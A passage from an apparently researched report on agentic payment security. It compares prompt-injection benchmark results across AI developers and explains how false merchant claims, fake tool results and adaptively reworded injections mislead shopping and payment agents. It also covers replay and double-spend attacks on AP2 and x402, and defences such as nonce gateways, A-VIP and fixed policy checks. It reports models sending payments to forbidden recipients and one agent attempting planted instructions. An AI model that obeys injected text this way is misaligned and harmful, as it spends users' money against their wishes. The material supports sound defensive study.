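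| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per attempt | 3.77% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per attempt | 0.21% | OpenAI |

Each company reports an improvement on its previous model. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 5.5% within fifteen attempts, against 2.0% for Opus 5. But the companies' figures can't be ranked against each other, because they used different attacks and safeguards. The difference in attacks led to GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 20.0% in one card and 27.0% in the other, on a benchmark with the same name and number of attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public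 services, which may have had them. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on.

Even the ranking of models can change with the test. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded slightly more often against Sol (3.77%) than against the smaller Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On Anthropic's version of the Gray Swan test, Sol was the most resistant of the three, with Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, which may partly explain Astra's low rate against it.

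Both Gray Swan tests replay fixed lists of attacks. Anthropic warns that a model can do well on known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones, and it also runs tests with attackers that adapt to the model. In the browser version of those tests, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios are a fair sample, the true attack success rate could still be about 2% per scenario.

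Anthropic tested safeguards for a browser agent running an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone. New safeguards reduced that to 1.4%. Anthropic's current products use probes that check tool results for content resembling an injected instruction, and some also use a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Neither safeguard clearly applies to a false stock claim, because the claim contains no instruction and adding a pair of shoes to a cart is an ordinary tool call.

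Google's models matter most for AP2's sample system, but Google had published less about them. In a comparison of developers' safety documents from June 2026, VentureBeat listed no prompt injection benchmark for the Gemini 3 models.

The developers' figures also measure something different from the AP2 tests. Gray Swan's attacks are designed to trigger a harmful action, whereas recommending the $118 shoes after reading that the $95 pair is unavailable looks like normal shopping. For example, attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded within fifteen attempts 20.8% of the time on Anthropic's version of the benchmark, but a false product claim changed the model's recommendation 41.1% of the time in a single reply.

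A separate OpenAI test is closer to shopping in that it counts unauthorised transactions. The tasks take place in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar items, so a model can go wrong without any injected text. Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases, and Astra in 6.8%. When OpenAI added its standard policy on when to ask the user for approval, Sol's rate fell to 7.4% and Astra's to 4.3%.

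### What a low rate means over many attempts

An attacker who can easily retry doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. At 0.2%, it is about 18%.

Real attempts are usually not independent. In Gray Swan's earlier test of Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and more than 99% within 100. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern when it operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat gave its rate as 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6%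 by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78.6% within eight attempts.

The formula overshoots because an average rate can combine easy and hard targets. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99. Its average rate is 1%, and repeating it doesn't raise that rate. If the rate were 1% in every scenario, repeating the attack would eventually succeed in all of them.

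An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. Rewording nearly tripled the success rate of the credential attack by Louck and colleagues. A defender can also reduce the number of attempts, for example by removing a merchant after the first suspicious listing.

A dishonest merchant may care more about the total number of successes than about the chance of at least one. Suppose 10,000 agents read the listing for the $118 shoes and 1% of them act on its false claim when they would otherwise have bought the $95 pair. On average, 100 users overpay by $23 each, for a total of $2,300. This average is the same whether or not the agents' decisions are independent. But if all the agents run on the same model, the outcome could be much more uneven, because one wording might mislead almost none of them and another might mislead most.

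### Can training solve the problem?

The case for training rests on falling rates and on Opus 5. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), calls Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Tests by Louck and colleagues, who are outside the company, support him and also cover false claims, which the usual training does not target. They accept that resistance appears trainable, and they advise developers to train models to verify a merchant's claims about stock or product lineage before relying on them.

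AP2 is built on the opposite assumption, that prevention is infeasible, and uses signed limits to contain the damage. OpenAI has also acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. On this view, training can make bad responses rarer but cannot rule them out for untested wording.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how low the attack success rate has to be, and who chooses the model. A company that runs one shopping agent can pick a resistant model and test it again after each update. AP2 has to work for every company that adopts it, including those that choose a cheap model or never test theirs, so its designers have good reason not to depend on the model. But the limits AP2 relies on instead let the $118 purchase through, and a model that questioned the stock claim could have prevented it.

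Future test scores may also be harder to interpret. Louck and colleagues have published their scenarios and labels, so developers can train models on them. A model could then score well without getting better at questioning unfamiliar claims. Louck and colleagues plan to keep the labels for some future scenarios private once models begin to train on the public set.

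## Can an approved payment be used twice, or for something else?

Yes, an approved payment can be used again, because a digital signature stays valid however often software presents it. A copy of an approval works as well as the original until the approval expires or someone marks it as used. Reusing an approval doesn't require misleading the model, so an agent that questions every claim in a product listing is just as exposed.

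Security engineers call the reuse of a payment approval "replay." In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and two colleagues at eBay (2026) distinguish two forms. In same-context replay, the merchant receives an approval a second time for the same order. In cross-context replay, an approval for one task or merchant is used to pay for another.

### Reuse without an attacker

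Suppose the user has approved the $95 pair of shoes. The agent sends the order and the approval to the merchant, but the connection times out before a reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the order never reached the merchant or the merchant completed it and the confirmation got lost, so it sends both again, as network software often does after a timeout. The second request's signature is as valid as the first's, so a merchant that checks only signatures may charge the user $190 and ship two pairs.

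Platforms that run many agents at once can pay twice for the same purchase if two agents pick it up. They can also mix up approvals. If one program sends a shoe order and a sock order through the same payment processor, a bug could attach the approval for the shoes to the socks. The signature would still be valid, so only comparing the approval with the order would reveal the mistake.

Logs also contain copies of working approvals when developers record full requests so they can trace faults later. An engineer who reruns logged requests to reproduce a bug could accidentally pay a second time. Lan and colleagues also consider someone with access to the monitoring system deliberately rerunning the requests.

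### A check at the moment of payment

Lan and colleagues propose a gateway that every payment request has to pass through before it reaches a merchant or payment company. It handles each request in this order:

1. It verifies the signature and rejects the approval if it is older than a set limit, such as 60 seconds.
2. It computes a hash from the details of the request and compares it with a hash inside the signed approval. If the two differ, it rejects the request.
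3. It looks up the approval's nonce in a register of used nonces. If the nonce is there, it rejects the request. If not, it adds the nonce. The lookup and the addition happen as one indivisible operation.
4. It forwards the request.

The hash in step 2 is

H = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, ‖ joins the values end to end, and the scope is the kind of action the approval allows. The gateway takes these values from the request as it arrives, including the agent's verified identity and the merchant's address.

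In step 3, the gateway has to look up and record the nonce in a single operation. Otherwise, two copies of an approval that arrive almost together could both pass the lookup before the nonce is recorded. The gateway can delete a nonce once its approval is too old to pass step 1, which keeps the register small.

Neither the context hash nor the nonce is enough alone. The context hash is the same each time the same order arrives, so it doesn't catch the repeated shoe order. The nonce shows only whether someone has used the approval. If the shoe approval goes to the wrong merchant first, its nonce is still unused, so a nonce check alone would let the payment through.

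| Checks in the gateway | Same order sent again | Approval diverted to another task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and age | Accepts | Accepts |
| Signature, age and context hash | Accepts | Rejects |
| Signature, age and nonce | Rejects | Accepts |
| All four | Rejects | Rejects |

Lan and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a simulation with many simultaneous requests. The full gateway intercepted all the attacks, while a baseline with only the signature and age checks intercepted none.

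These two figures follow almost directly from the set-up. The researchers built the baseline without a context hash or a nonce register, to match their reading of what AP2 required, so it couldn't reject a validly signed copy. The simulation shows that the design works as intended, but not how often live payment systems accept reused approvals, since a merchant may have its own protection against duplicate orders.

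The gateway took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions per second. Most of that time was spent checking the signature, which any verifier has to do. The context hash added about 0.2 milliseconds and the nonce register about 1 millisecond. The register peaked at roughly 12 MB, but the test lasted only ten seconds and recorded at most 100,000 nonces. At the same rate, a register that kept nonces for 60 seconds would hold 600,000, or about 72 MB, which is still small.

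The design handles legitimate retries less completely. If the merchant completed the first shoe order, the gateway rejects the second, and the user pays once. But the agent can't tell from the rejection whether the shoes are on their way. If the merchant's system failed just after the gateway recorded the nonce, the retry fails too, and the user has no shoes and an approval that can't be used again. A merchant could avoid this by storing the result of each order and returning it whenever the same order arrives again.

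Lan and colleagues also write that the gateway needs no change to AP2's mandate format. But it can work only if the mandate's issuer includes a nonce and a context hash in the signed data.

The gateway doesn't protect an agent that has been misled, as its designers acknowledge. If a false stock claim leads the agent to order the $118 pair, the order still has an unused nonce and the right context. The same is true of a second payment that a seller has talked the agent into approving.

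### What AP2 changed in version 0.2

Lan and colleagues published their paper in February 2026 and, according to Aviv and colleagues, studied version 0.1 of AP2. Version 0.2 followed in April with defences against replay. The hashes that tie both mandates to the merchant's order work much like the context hash in Lan and colleagues' gateway, except that they cover the order instead of the task. If the shoe order arrives twice and the merchant hasn't changed it, the hash matches both times, so the merchant has to keep a record that it has already completed the order. Aviv and colleagues say that in a secure AP2 system, a closed mandate may authorise only one execution, and whoever verifies it has to reject expired or repeated mandates.

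#### Several orders under one open mandate

An open mandate is harder to protect because the agent can produce any number of closed mandates from it. In the shoe example with the user absent, the open mandates allow one pair, from either seller, for up to $120. The agent could approve the $95 pair from one seller and the $118 pair from the other. Each seller would see an order for one pair at a permitted price and accept it, so the user would pay $213 for two pairs.

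AP2's guidance calls this a double spend. The agent must not sign a second overlapping mandate until it has a receipt that rejects the first, and those receipts must be protected so that the language model can't tamper with them. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but the guidance doesn't oblige them to. This division of duties is odd because AP2 treats every shopping agent as a potential attacker, yet the binding rules here apply to the shopping agent and not to the companies that could enforce them from outside.

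The rule does help a well-behaved agent after a timeout. If the agent has no receipt, it is not allowed to sign a new approval for the shoes, but it can resend the old one. A merchant that keeps a record of completed orders will recognise the old approval. A new one could look like a separate purchase, and a check for repeated mandates would not stop it.

#### Budgets that cover several purchases

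Some users want an open mandate to cover more than one order. Suppose a user approves repeat purchases of running socks, up to $60 in total. A single $25 order is within that limit, but a third would bring the total to $75. Aviv and colleagues allow an open mandate to be reused only if its terms permit repeat purchases and the total stays within every cumulative limit.

Somebody therefore has to keep a running total. A credential provider can do this if all the payments pass through it, but a merchant that sees only its own order can't. The provider also has to check and update the total in one indivisible operation, as with the nonce register. Otherwise, two orders that arrive at the same time could each fit within the money that is left but together exceed it. If different companies verify the payments, they would need to share the total.

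Aviv and colleagues still count replay among their 48 threats to version 0.2. They rate it medium, at 6.3 out of 10 for a system with one shopping agent and 6.7 for one where several agents can use the same authorisation at once.

### Five conditions for an x402 payment

When an x402 payment is reused, the seller is more likely to lose money than the customer. The blockchain accepts each nonce only once, so repeating an ordinary x402 authorisation doesn't charge the customer twice. But the server may already have delivered its data by the time the blockchain rejects the second payment, and the seller can't take the data back.

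Ling and colleagues derived five conditions for a sound x402 payment from the protocol's specification, earlier research on payment security and vendors' documentation. They then looked for faults that violate these conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A fault that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment integrity | Every delivery has a confirmed payment from the customer to the seller | The facilitator refuses to settle after the server has delivered |
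| Value consistency | The payment covers the price | Several requests rely on the same allowance, which can't cover them all |
| Context binding | An approval works only for the resource it was meant for | A payment for one resource buys another at the same price |
| Authorisation uniqueness | One approval buys one delivery | Requests that arrive together receive two deliveries for one payment |
| Execution conservation | Costly work starts only once the payment is confirmed or the money is locked | A server runs an AI model first and tries to collect afterwards |

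The fault in context binding comes from the protocol. An x402 message can name the resource, but the customer's signature doesn't cover that field. The specification leaves the software development kits (SDKs) that sellers build on to check that a payment was meant for the requested resource, and none of Coinbase's four official SDKs did this soundly. The Java version, for example, compared the requested address with the unsigned field, which a customer can alter. The seller still receives the listed price, so the fault mostly undermines other rules, such as limits on stock or on who may see a resource.

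A payment authorisation can be used more than once if the seller delivers as soon as verification succeeds. Several requests with the same authorisation can pass verification before the blockchain records the nonce as used, so the seller fulfils them all but is paid only once.

The remaining faults mainly affect services whose price isn't known in advance, such as an AI model that charges by the length of its answer. The customer signs an approval for a maximum amount, and the seller deducts the actual cost later. Checking the allowance doesn't reserve any of it, so fifty requests can all pass the check even if the allowance covers only a few of them.

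#### What happened on live systems

Ling and colleagues ran their attacks against resources and accounts of their own, some of them on live payment infrastructure.

| Fault | Where they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment used for another resource | Their own merchant | Worked in 100 of 100 rounds |
| Duplicate delivery | Coinbase's official facilitator, with their own merchant | Two deliveries for one payment in 6% of 50 rounds |
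| Overdrawn allowance | Thirdweb's AI service on the Arbitrum blockchain | 50 requests served, 4 paid for |
| Settlement above the rate limit | The same service | 50 requests served, 5 paid for |

In the two results from Thirdweb, a company that provides blockchain software, about 98% and 87% of the delivered value went unpaid. The amounts were tiny, with the service delivered in the overdraft test worth less than five cents. But unpaid shares that large would matter to a seller that pays for the computing behind every answer.

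To find out how common the conditions for these faults were, the researchers examined all 24,875 resources in a public Coinbase registry on 7 June 2026 and, after removing duplicates, counted 915 merchants on 868 hosts. Of these merchants, 99.6% offered only the fixed-price payment type, whose signature doesn't include the resource. Swapping one resource for another also requires two resources at the same price, which 331 hosts (38%) had. Only 39 resources, from eight merchants, offered the riskier payment type with a spending allowance.

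These figures measure exposure, since a seller may have added its own checks. The registry is also a poor sample of actual business, because only 6.9% of the sellers receiving x402 payments on Base, a blockchain launched by Coinbase, appeared in it. Payment records show a failure rate of about 0.02% and no repeated nonces, but they can't show whether a server delivered twice for one payment, because that payment looks ordinary. However, Ling and colleagues cite an outside incident report in which four of five simultaneous requests received the same proof of payment.

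### Service without payment, and payment without service

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) starts from a simpler rule, that a server should grant a resource exactly once for each payment that settles for it. A server breaks this rule if it delivers without being paid, or if the customer pays and gets nothing. Four of the five attacks lead to one of these outcomes, and the fifth steers an agent towards a bad seller before any payment begins.

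#### Service without payment

Li and colleagues sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of one payment to a public server. In the round with the most duplicates, the server granted 248 of the requests but collected only one payment of $0.001. The paper's introduction refers to "production" servers, but its methods section describes all four as public servers on a test network, where the currency has no value. The result shows that a running server can fail this way, but not that a commercial seller lost money.

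After a correct payment, a server can also deliver the paid resource to others who haven't paid, because web servers often keep copies of recent responses to save work. When Li and colleagues put nginx, a common web server, in front of a paid resource and turned on its cache, all 1,000 unpaid requests received the stored response. Adding an instruction not to store the response reduced the number to zero. They found the same fault on one of the public test servers.

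A blockchain can also drop a recent payment when its participants settle on a different version of the latest blocks. If the server has already delivered the resource, it loses the money. Li and colleagues put the risk at up to 5.18% with an honest facilitator, but this assumes that 5% of payments would be reversed, and they saw no reversals on the test network during their measurements. Waiting for more blocks to confirm the payment lowers the risk but slows the purchase. In their model, waiting for twelve confirmations lengthened the typical gap between delivery and final settlement from 1.6 to 25.1 seconds, so they recommend at least three confirmations for resources under $1 and twelve for those above $10.

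#### Payment without service

A customer can lose money because x402's usual signature doesn't specify who may submit the payment to the blockchain. Anyone who sees the authorisation on its way to the server, such as the operator of a machine that relays the traffic, can submit it first. The money still goes to the seller, but the nonce has been used, so the facilitator's attempt fails and the server treats the request as unpaid.

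Li and colleagues produced this outcome with a server on a test network, which took 0.0001 units of test currency and then refused the request. Whoever submits the payment early gains nothing directly and pays a network fee of about a cent, so the motive is more likely disruption. Ling and colleagues note that x402's standard payments are irreversible and that refunds are up to the seller, so the customer has little recourse within the protocol.

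A shopping agent could easily make the loss worse by signing a new authorisation, because the server's refusal looks the same as if the payment had never arrived. The agent would then pay twice for one answer.

### What vendors have fixed

The two studies propose similar repairs. The customer's signature should cover the resource, and the server or facilitator should mark an authorisation as in use before anything is delivered. Li and colleagues also propose that the customer name the facilitator allowed to submit the payment. For services with variable prices, Ling and colleagues suggest holding the maximum amount in advance and refunding what the customer doesn't use.

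Ling and colleagues built a version of their defences and tried 500 attacks on it. None succeeded, so the true success rate for attacks like those is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. The defences added about 28 milliseconds to a typical request. They didn't test swapping one resource for another, because a seller can't fix that alone. The protocol has to change what the customer signs, and the SDKs have to adopt that change.

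Li and colleagues examined three SDKs, one from Coinbase and two from other developers. All three rejected expired payments, but none tied a payment to a specific resource. Coinbase's SDK settled the payment before releasing the resource, while the Python SDK, and the Rust SDK in its faster mode, released the resource before settling the payment.

Ling and colleagues reported their findings to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. The closest repair they describe is a March 2026 change to the x402 code for payments on the Solana blockchain. The changed code keeps a record of each payment in progress for 120 seconds and rejects duplicates. In mid-May 2026, Solana carried 35% of x402 transactions, while Base, where the researchers had obtained duplicate deliveries, carried 54%. In February 2026, Coinbase fixed a separate fault that produced invalid signatures when its software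 signed several payments at once.

Li and colleagues sent Coinbase three reports, which covered who may submit a payment, the missing link between a payment and the resource it was meant to buy, and registration in Coinbase's directory of sellers. Neither study describes a fix for the missing link.

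## Which checks stop a redirected payment?

Ordinary software can stop a redirected payment when the order or payment contains something wrong, such as an unknown payee, an extra item or a changed price. A false claim that leads an agent to choose a more expensive product introduces none of these problems. Current checks can at most warn the user in that case, and in one proposed defence, setting a spending limit turns the warning off.

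### AP2's limits, and a sample agent that has none

AP2 relies on the limits in open mandates to cap the damage a misled agent can do. This works only if someone has written suitable limits. Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present writes none, and Louck and colleagues point out that, according to the tests in AP2's software kit, an empty list of limits never produces a violation.

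The sample doesn't break AP2's rules, under which a user who is present approves the finished order instead. But then only the user's reading of the confirmation screen limits the loss.

The sample agent for absent users sets a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues ran AP2's checking code on the results of attacks that had succeeded on 27 models, to see which attacks those two limits would have stopped.

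| What the attack changed | Successful attacks | Effect of the two limits |
|---|---|---|
| The payee | 634 | The payee list rejects all of them |
| The price, from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum set at the requested price rejects all of them |
| The contents, with an extra item at the same total | 597 | Neither limit rejects any |
| The choice of product | 567 | A tight maximum rejects all of them, a generous one does not |

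No agent ran with the limits in place, so the table shows what the code would have rejected, not how an agent would have responded to a rejection. AP2's limit on items could catch the extra item, but the dishonest merchant would enforce it.

### A-VIP's three checks

Louck and colleagues propose A-VIP, a defence that runs alongside AP2. It has a separate check for each thing a merchant's text can redirect: the credential lookup, the contents of the order and the choice of product.

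#### The credential lookup

A-VIP removes the customer's email address from the agent's request to the wallet:

1. The agent sends the wallet a session number, the hash of the cart and the merchant's identifier.
2. The wallet looks up which user logged in to that session. It returns a token that contains no information about the user.
3. The agent passes the token to the merchant's payment company.
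4. The payment company presents the token with the signed cart. The wallet releases the card's label only if the token is unused and still valid, the right company is presenting it, and the cart matches the hash from step 1.

An agent that follows a planted instruction to look up another customer has nowhere to enter that customer's address. Louck and colleagues tested the design with a model checker, a program that explores every state a small system can reach. The checker found no way for a leak to occur in a system with three users, two sessions and three merchants, one of which was malicious. This supports the design, but a wallet could still implement it badly.

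Unlike an ordinary access check at the wallet, the design also stops anyone from using the token for another cart or through another payment company. However, it is slow to introduce because both wallets and payment companies have to change their software. Louck and colleagues say A-VIP meets the requirement of "no merchant re-onboarding", but their plan has each merchant pass an onboarding step before switching to tokens, and merchants remain exposed until they switch.

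#### The contents of the order

When the agent displays products, A-VIP saves the product number, price and currency from each listing. It later accepts a signed order only if:

- every item is one that a merchant displayed, at the displayed price and in the same currency;
- the quantity is no higher than the user requested;
- the total equals the sum of the lines;
- the payee is the merchant that displayed the product.

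It also rejects replayed approvals. These checks compare numbers and identifiers, not the product description, so rewording the description does not help an attacker.

The checks rejected all seven kinds of altered order that Louck and colleagues defined. The researchers also report no false positives, but on limited evidence. They measured false positives only on 68 orders from false-claim attacks, all of which matched their listings, and otherwise argue that checks based on simple arithmetic can't reject a legitimate order. A legitimate order could still fail if the shop adds a charge late. A-VIP accepts tax and shipping only as separate lines that the merchant displayed or the user's request covers, and many shops don't calculate shipping until they have an address.

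The saved listing also has to be accurate. Louck and colleagues have the shopping agent save it and assume that the agent is honest, whereas AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. It would be safer to have ordinary software save the listing before the model reads it.

#### The choice of product

An order placed because of a false claim about stock still matches its listing, so the checks above accept it. The remaining clue is the price, so A-VIP finds the cheapest product in the catalogue that satisfies the request and asks the user to confirm the extra spending if the order costs more. If the user has stated a budget, A-VIP treats any amount within it as already approved.

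In the shoe example, the user set a limit of $120, and a false claim led the agent to the $118 pair.

| A-VIP check | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Credential lookup | The token belongs to the user's own session | Pass |
| Payee | The seller that displayed the pair | Pass |
| Item, price, quantity and total | One displayed pair at $118 | Pass |
| Spending warning | $118 is within the stated limit of $120 | No warning |

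Without the $120 limit, A-VIP would have compared the order with the $95 pair and asked the user to approve the extra $23. A user who sets a limit is therefore less protected from this attack than one who doesn't.

The comparison also has to ignore the disputed claim in another listing that the $95 pair is unavailable. If the software dropped that pair from the catalogue because of the claim, the $118 pair would become the cheapest match and the software would have no reason to give a warning.

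Louck and colleagues applied the rule to the 68 orders from successful false-claim attacks, and it flagged all of them. This follows almost directly from the rule, because the promoted product always cost more than the cheapest match. They also tested 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. The rule required confirmation for all 16 requests without a budget and for none of the 8 with one. They conclude that stating a budget removes unnecessary confirmations without weakening the protection. The shoe example shows that the protection does weaken against attacks that stay within the budget.

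A stricter rule could compare the order with the cheapest match even when the user has set a limit. It would flag the $118 pair, but it would also bring back the prompts for people who wanted the better product. Neither rule helps if the dishonest merchant matches the lowest price, or if it sells an unwanted accessory and the main product under one product number.

#### The text scanner and an attacker who adapts

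A-VIP also includes a scanner that looks for suspicious instructions in merchants' text. It flagged all 24 attacks in one test and blocked 23 of them. It blocked none of 1,000 honest orders, but wrongly blocked 6 of 50 deliberately difficult honest texts, such as developer documentation and store policies in several languages.

Louck and colleagues then had two text generators rewrite the attacks, using the scanner's result after each attempt to try again. The rewritten text got past the scanner for 79% of the instructions to alter an order and 17% of those to look up another customer's card. The lookup and order checks don't depend on the scanner, so evading it doesn't get a forged order through. Louck and colleagues therefore treat the scanner as a secondary defence.

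### A fixed policy check against human attackers

A simpler defence is a program between the model and the payment tool that refuses any transfer the owner's policy forbids. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested such a check on attacks from a public contest with $6,500 in prizes. Participants chatted with a payment agent at a simulated bank and tried to make it send money to recipients its policy did not allow. They made 4,371 attacks in 1,128 sessions.

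Uchibeke replayed the attacks on 14 models from eight companies. In one set-up, the bank carried out whatever transfer the model requested, and in the other, the policy check examined each request first. The models, prompts and settings were the same in both. He also replayed each attack with only the attacker's last message and with the full series of messages.

The main comparison uses the three contest levels at which the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others.

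| | Model alone | With the policy check |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The totals differ because Uchibeke didn't complete every combination in both set-ups. In the 68,970 pairs of runs with the same model, attack and form, the counts were 105 and 0. The check reached zero while allowing 25,453 of 25,640 requested transfers. It refused the other 187, of which 148 had a forbidden recipient.

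Attackers caused 112 of the 140 forbidden payments by writing a fake result from the bank's recipient-verification tool into their own messages. This trick worked on seven of the 14 models. It caused no forbidden payments when the policy check was in place, because the program compares the actual recipient with the list and does not use the conversation.

#### What a count of zero can show

Zero failures in a finite test don't prove that the failure rate is zero. Suppose each session had the same independent chance *p* of producing a forbidden payment despite the check. The chance of 790 sessions without one, which is how many sessions the three levels drew on, would be (1 − *p*)⁷⁹⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

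(1 − *p*)⁷⁹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / 790 ≈ 3 / 790 ≈ 0.38%

Uchibeke counts sessions because attacks by the same person tend to resemble each other. One session produced 67 of the 140 forbidden payments, and only 24 sessions produced any. Treating all 69,297 runs as independent would give a bound of 0.0043%, which would be far too tight.

The study counts payments to recipients who aren't on the list, and the check refuses those payments, so the count should always be zero if the code is correct. The more informative results are that the models failed in about 0.18% of runs without the check, that this implementation had no visible fault, and that permitted payments still went through.

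Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the policy check, and he designed, ran and analysed the benchmark himself. He released the data and the analysis code, so others can recount the payments. The benchmark included no honest customers, so it can't measure how often the check would block a legitimate payment. Its attackers also wrote to the agent directly, so its rates are a poor guide to how often a malicious product listing would succeed.

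#### An allowed recipient can still be the wrong one

Without the check, the models requested a payment in 79.4% of runs at the contest level that permitted one recipient and required an audit code. For 809 of that level's 1,293 attacks, all 14 models paid the permitted recipient. The policy allowed documented transfers to that recipient, so these payments were not necessarily mistakes. But every request came from someone trying to cheat the bank, and Uchibeke did not assess whether the stated reasons were genuine. He warns against treating a permitted recipient as proof that a payment is legitimate.

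In the shoe example, the user has permitted both sellers, so a policy check of this kind would allow either pair.

### Checking what a blockchain transaction does

On a blockchain, a list of permitted recipients can fail to control where money goes, because a permitted recipient may be a program whose owner can change how it works. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a guard that checks a transaction's effects and accounts for changes made after the check. The guard holds the signing key, so the agent can only propose transactions.

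1. The guard runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records what the wallet would gain and lose.
2. It refuses the transaction if money would go to an unlisted person, if an untrusted program would keep permission to spend from the wallet, or if the wallet would lose ownership of something it controls.
3. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that break a rule, looks for any prices within 0.5% of the current ones at which the loss would be too high. In the tests, the limit was 3% of the value sent plus $25 for each transaction, and $5,000 for a whole session.
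4. The guard writes conditions for the final result, such as a minimum amount that the payee has to receive. The solver confirms that any result that meets the conditions also satisfies the limits.
5. The wallet carries out the transaction and tests the conditions in one indivisible operation. If a condition fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction.

Steps 4 and 5 deal with an attacker who waits for the check to finish. For example, the owner of a digital currency could set its transfer fee to zero during the check and then raise it to 90%, so that the payee receives only a tenth of the payment. The wallet would still send exactly the expected amount, so only the condition on how much the payee receives would reveal the problem.

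Ghosh compared the guard with two simpler ones in 260 scripted scenarios.

| Guard | Harmful scenarios stopped (of 140) | Honest scenarios passed (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted programs and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Steps 1 to 3 only | 57.9% | 97.5% |
| Full guard | 93.6% | 97.5% |

In 50 of the harmful scenarios, something changed after the check. The guard missed all 50 when it used only the first three steps, but the full guard prevented the attacker from gaining anything in any of them. Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, and he cautions that the percentages don't predict how well the guard would work against real attacks.

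The full guard failed in nine scenarios. In each, the agent made 20 to 30 trades through an attacker's exchange and lost about 1.8% per trade, which was within the 3% limit. The session limit eventually stopped the trades, after a loss of up to $4,760. The $120 limit in the shoe example has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because a loss within the limits looks like ordinary spending. Tighter limits would reduce the loss but block more honest activity. In a separate test, the session limit refused nine of 200 ordinary transactions.

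#### Twenty episodes with live agents

The scripted scenarios assume somebody has already misled the agent. Ghosh also gave ten wallet tasks to two live agents, one using Claude Opus 5.5 and the other a smaller Claude Haiku model, for 20 episodes in total. Six of the tasks contained planted text.

Most of the attacks failed before they reached the guard. For example, both agents ignored a fake invoice and a fake exchange. Haiku reported that it had tried to follow two other planted instructions, but a safety filter in the software running the agent blocked those tool calls. Both agents proposed a deposit into a fake bridge, a service that claims to move money between blockchains, but the guard blocked it.

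That refusal is weak evidence that the guard can recognise a fake. The guard would also refuse a real bridge, which likewise takes money without an immediate return, unless the owner had approved it beforehand. The episodes suggest that capable agents and fixed checks catch different attacks, but only one attack reached the guard, so they can't show how often the combination would work. Ghosh also told the agents they were working on a test system, which may have made them more careful.

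### Separating untrusted text, or adding a second model

Other defences act on the agent's reading or reasoning. CaMeL divides the work between a privileged model, which plans the steps from the user's request, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but can't call tools. MELON runs the agent a second time and compares the results. Task Shield uses a model to check whether each action serves the user's task. The table compares their overhead with that of the fixed checks. The figures for these three defences come from Louck and colleagues, who propose A-VIP as an alternative.

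| Defence | Main cost |
|---|---|
| CaMeL | The agent's usefulness falls by several percentage points |
| MELON | Seconds of extra computing time |
| Task Shield | About $1 per thousand requests |
| A-VIP | About 20 milliseconds, with no extra model call |
| Proof-Gated Signing | About 0.16 seconds, plus $0.10 to $3.08 in blockchain fees at the prices Ghosh assumes |

Louck and colleagues argue that an extra model call takes too long and costs too much for a payment gateway. Whether it does depends on the purchase. Task Shield costs $0.001 per request, which is negligible for a $95 pair of shoes but would double the cost of a $0.001 web request. A few seconds' delay also matters little to someone waiting for a parcel.

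It is less clear whether these defences would catch a false claim. Under CaMeL, a listing can't add a step to the plan. But choosing a product depends on what the listings say, so a false stock claim could probably affect the choice without changing any step.

Classifiers that scan text for planted instructions have a similar problem. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test with pairs of professional emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause claimed an authorisation that the user had not given. The classifier Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The wording alone doesn't show whether an email is an attack, because the same clause would be harmless if the user had given the authorisation.

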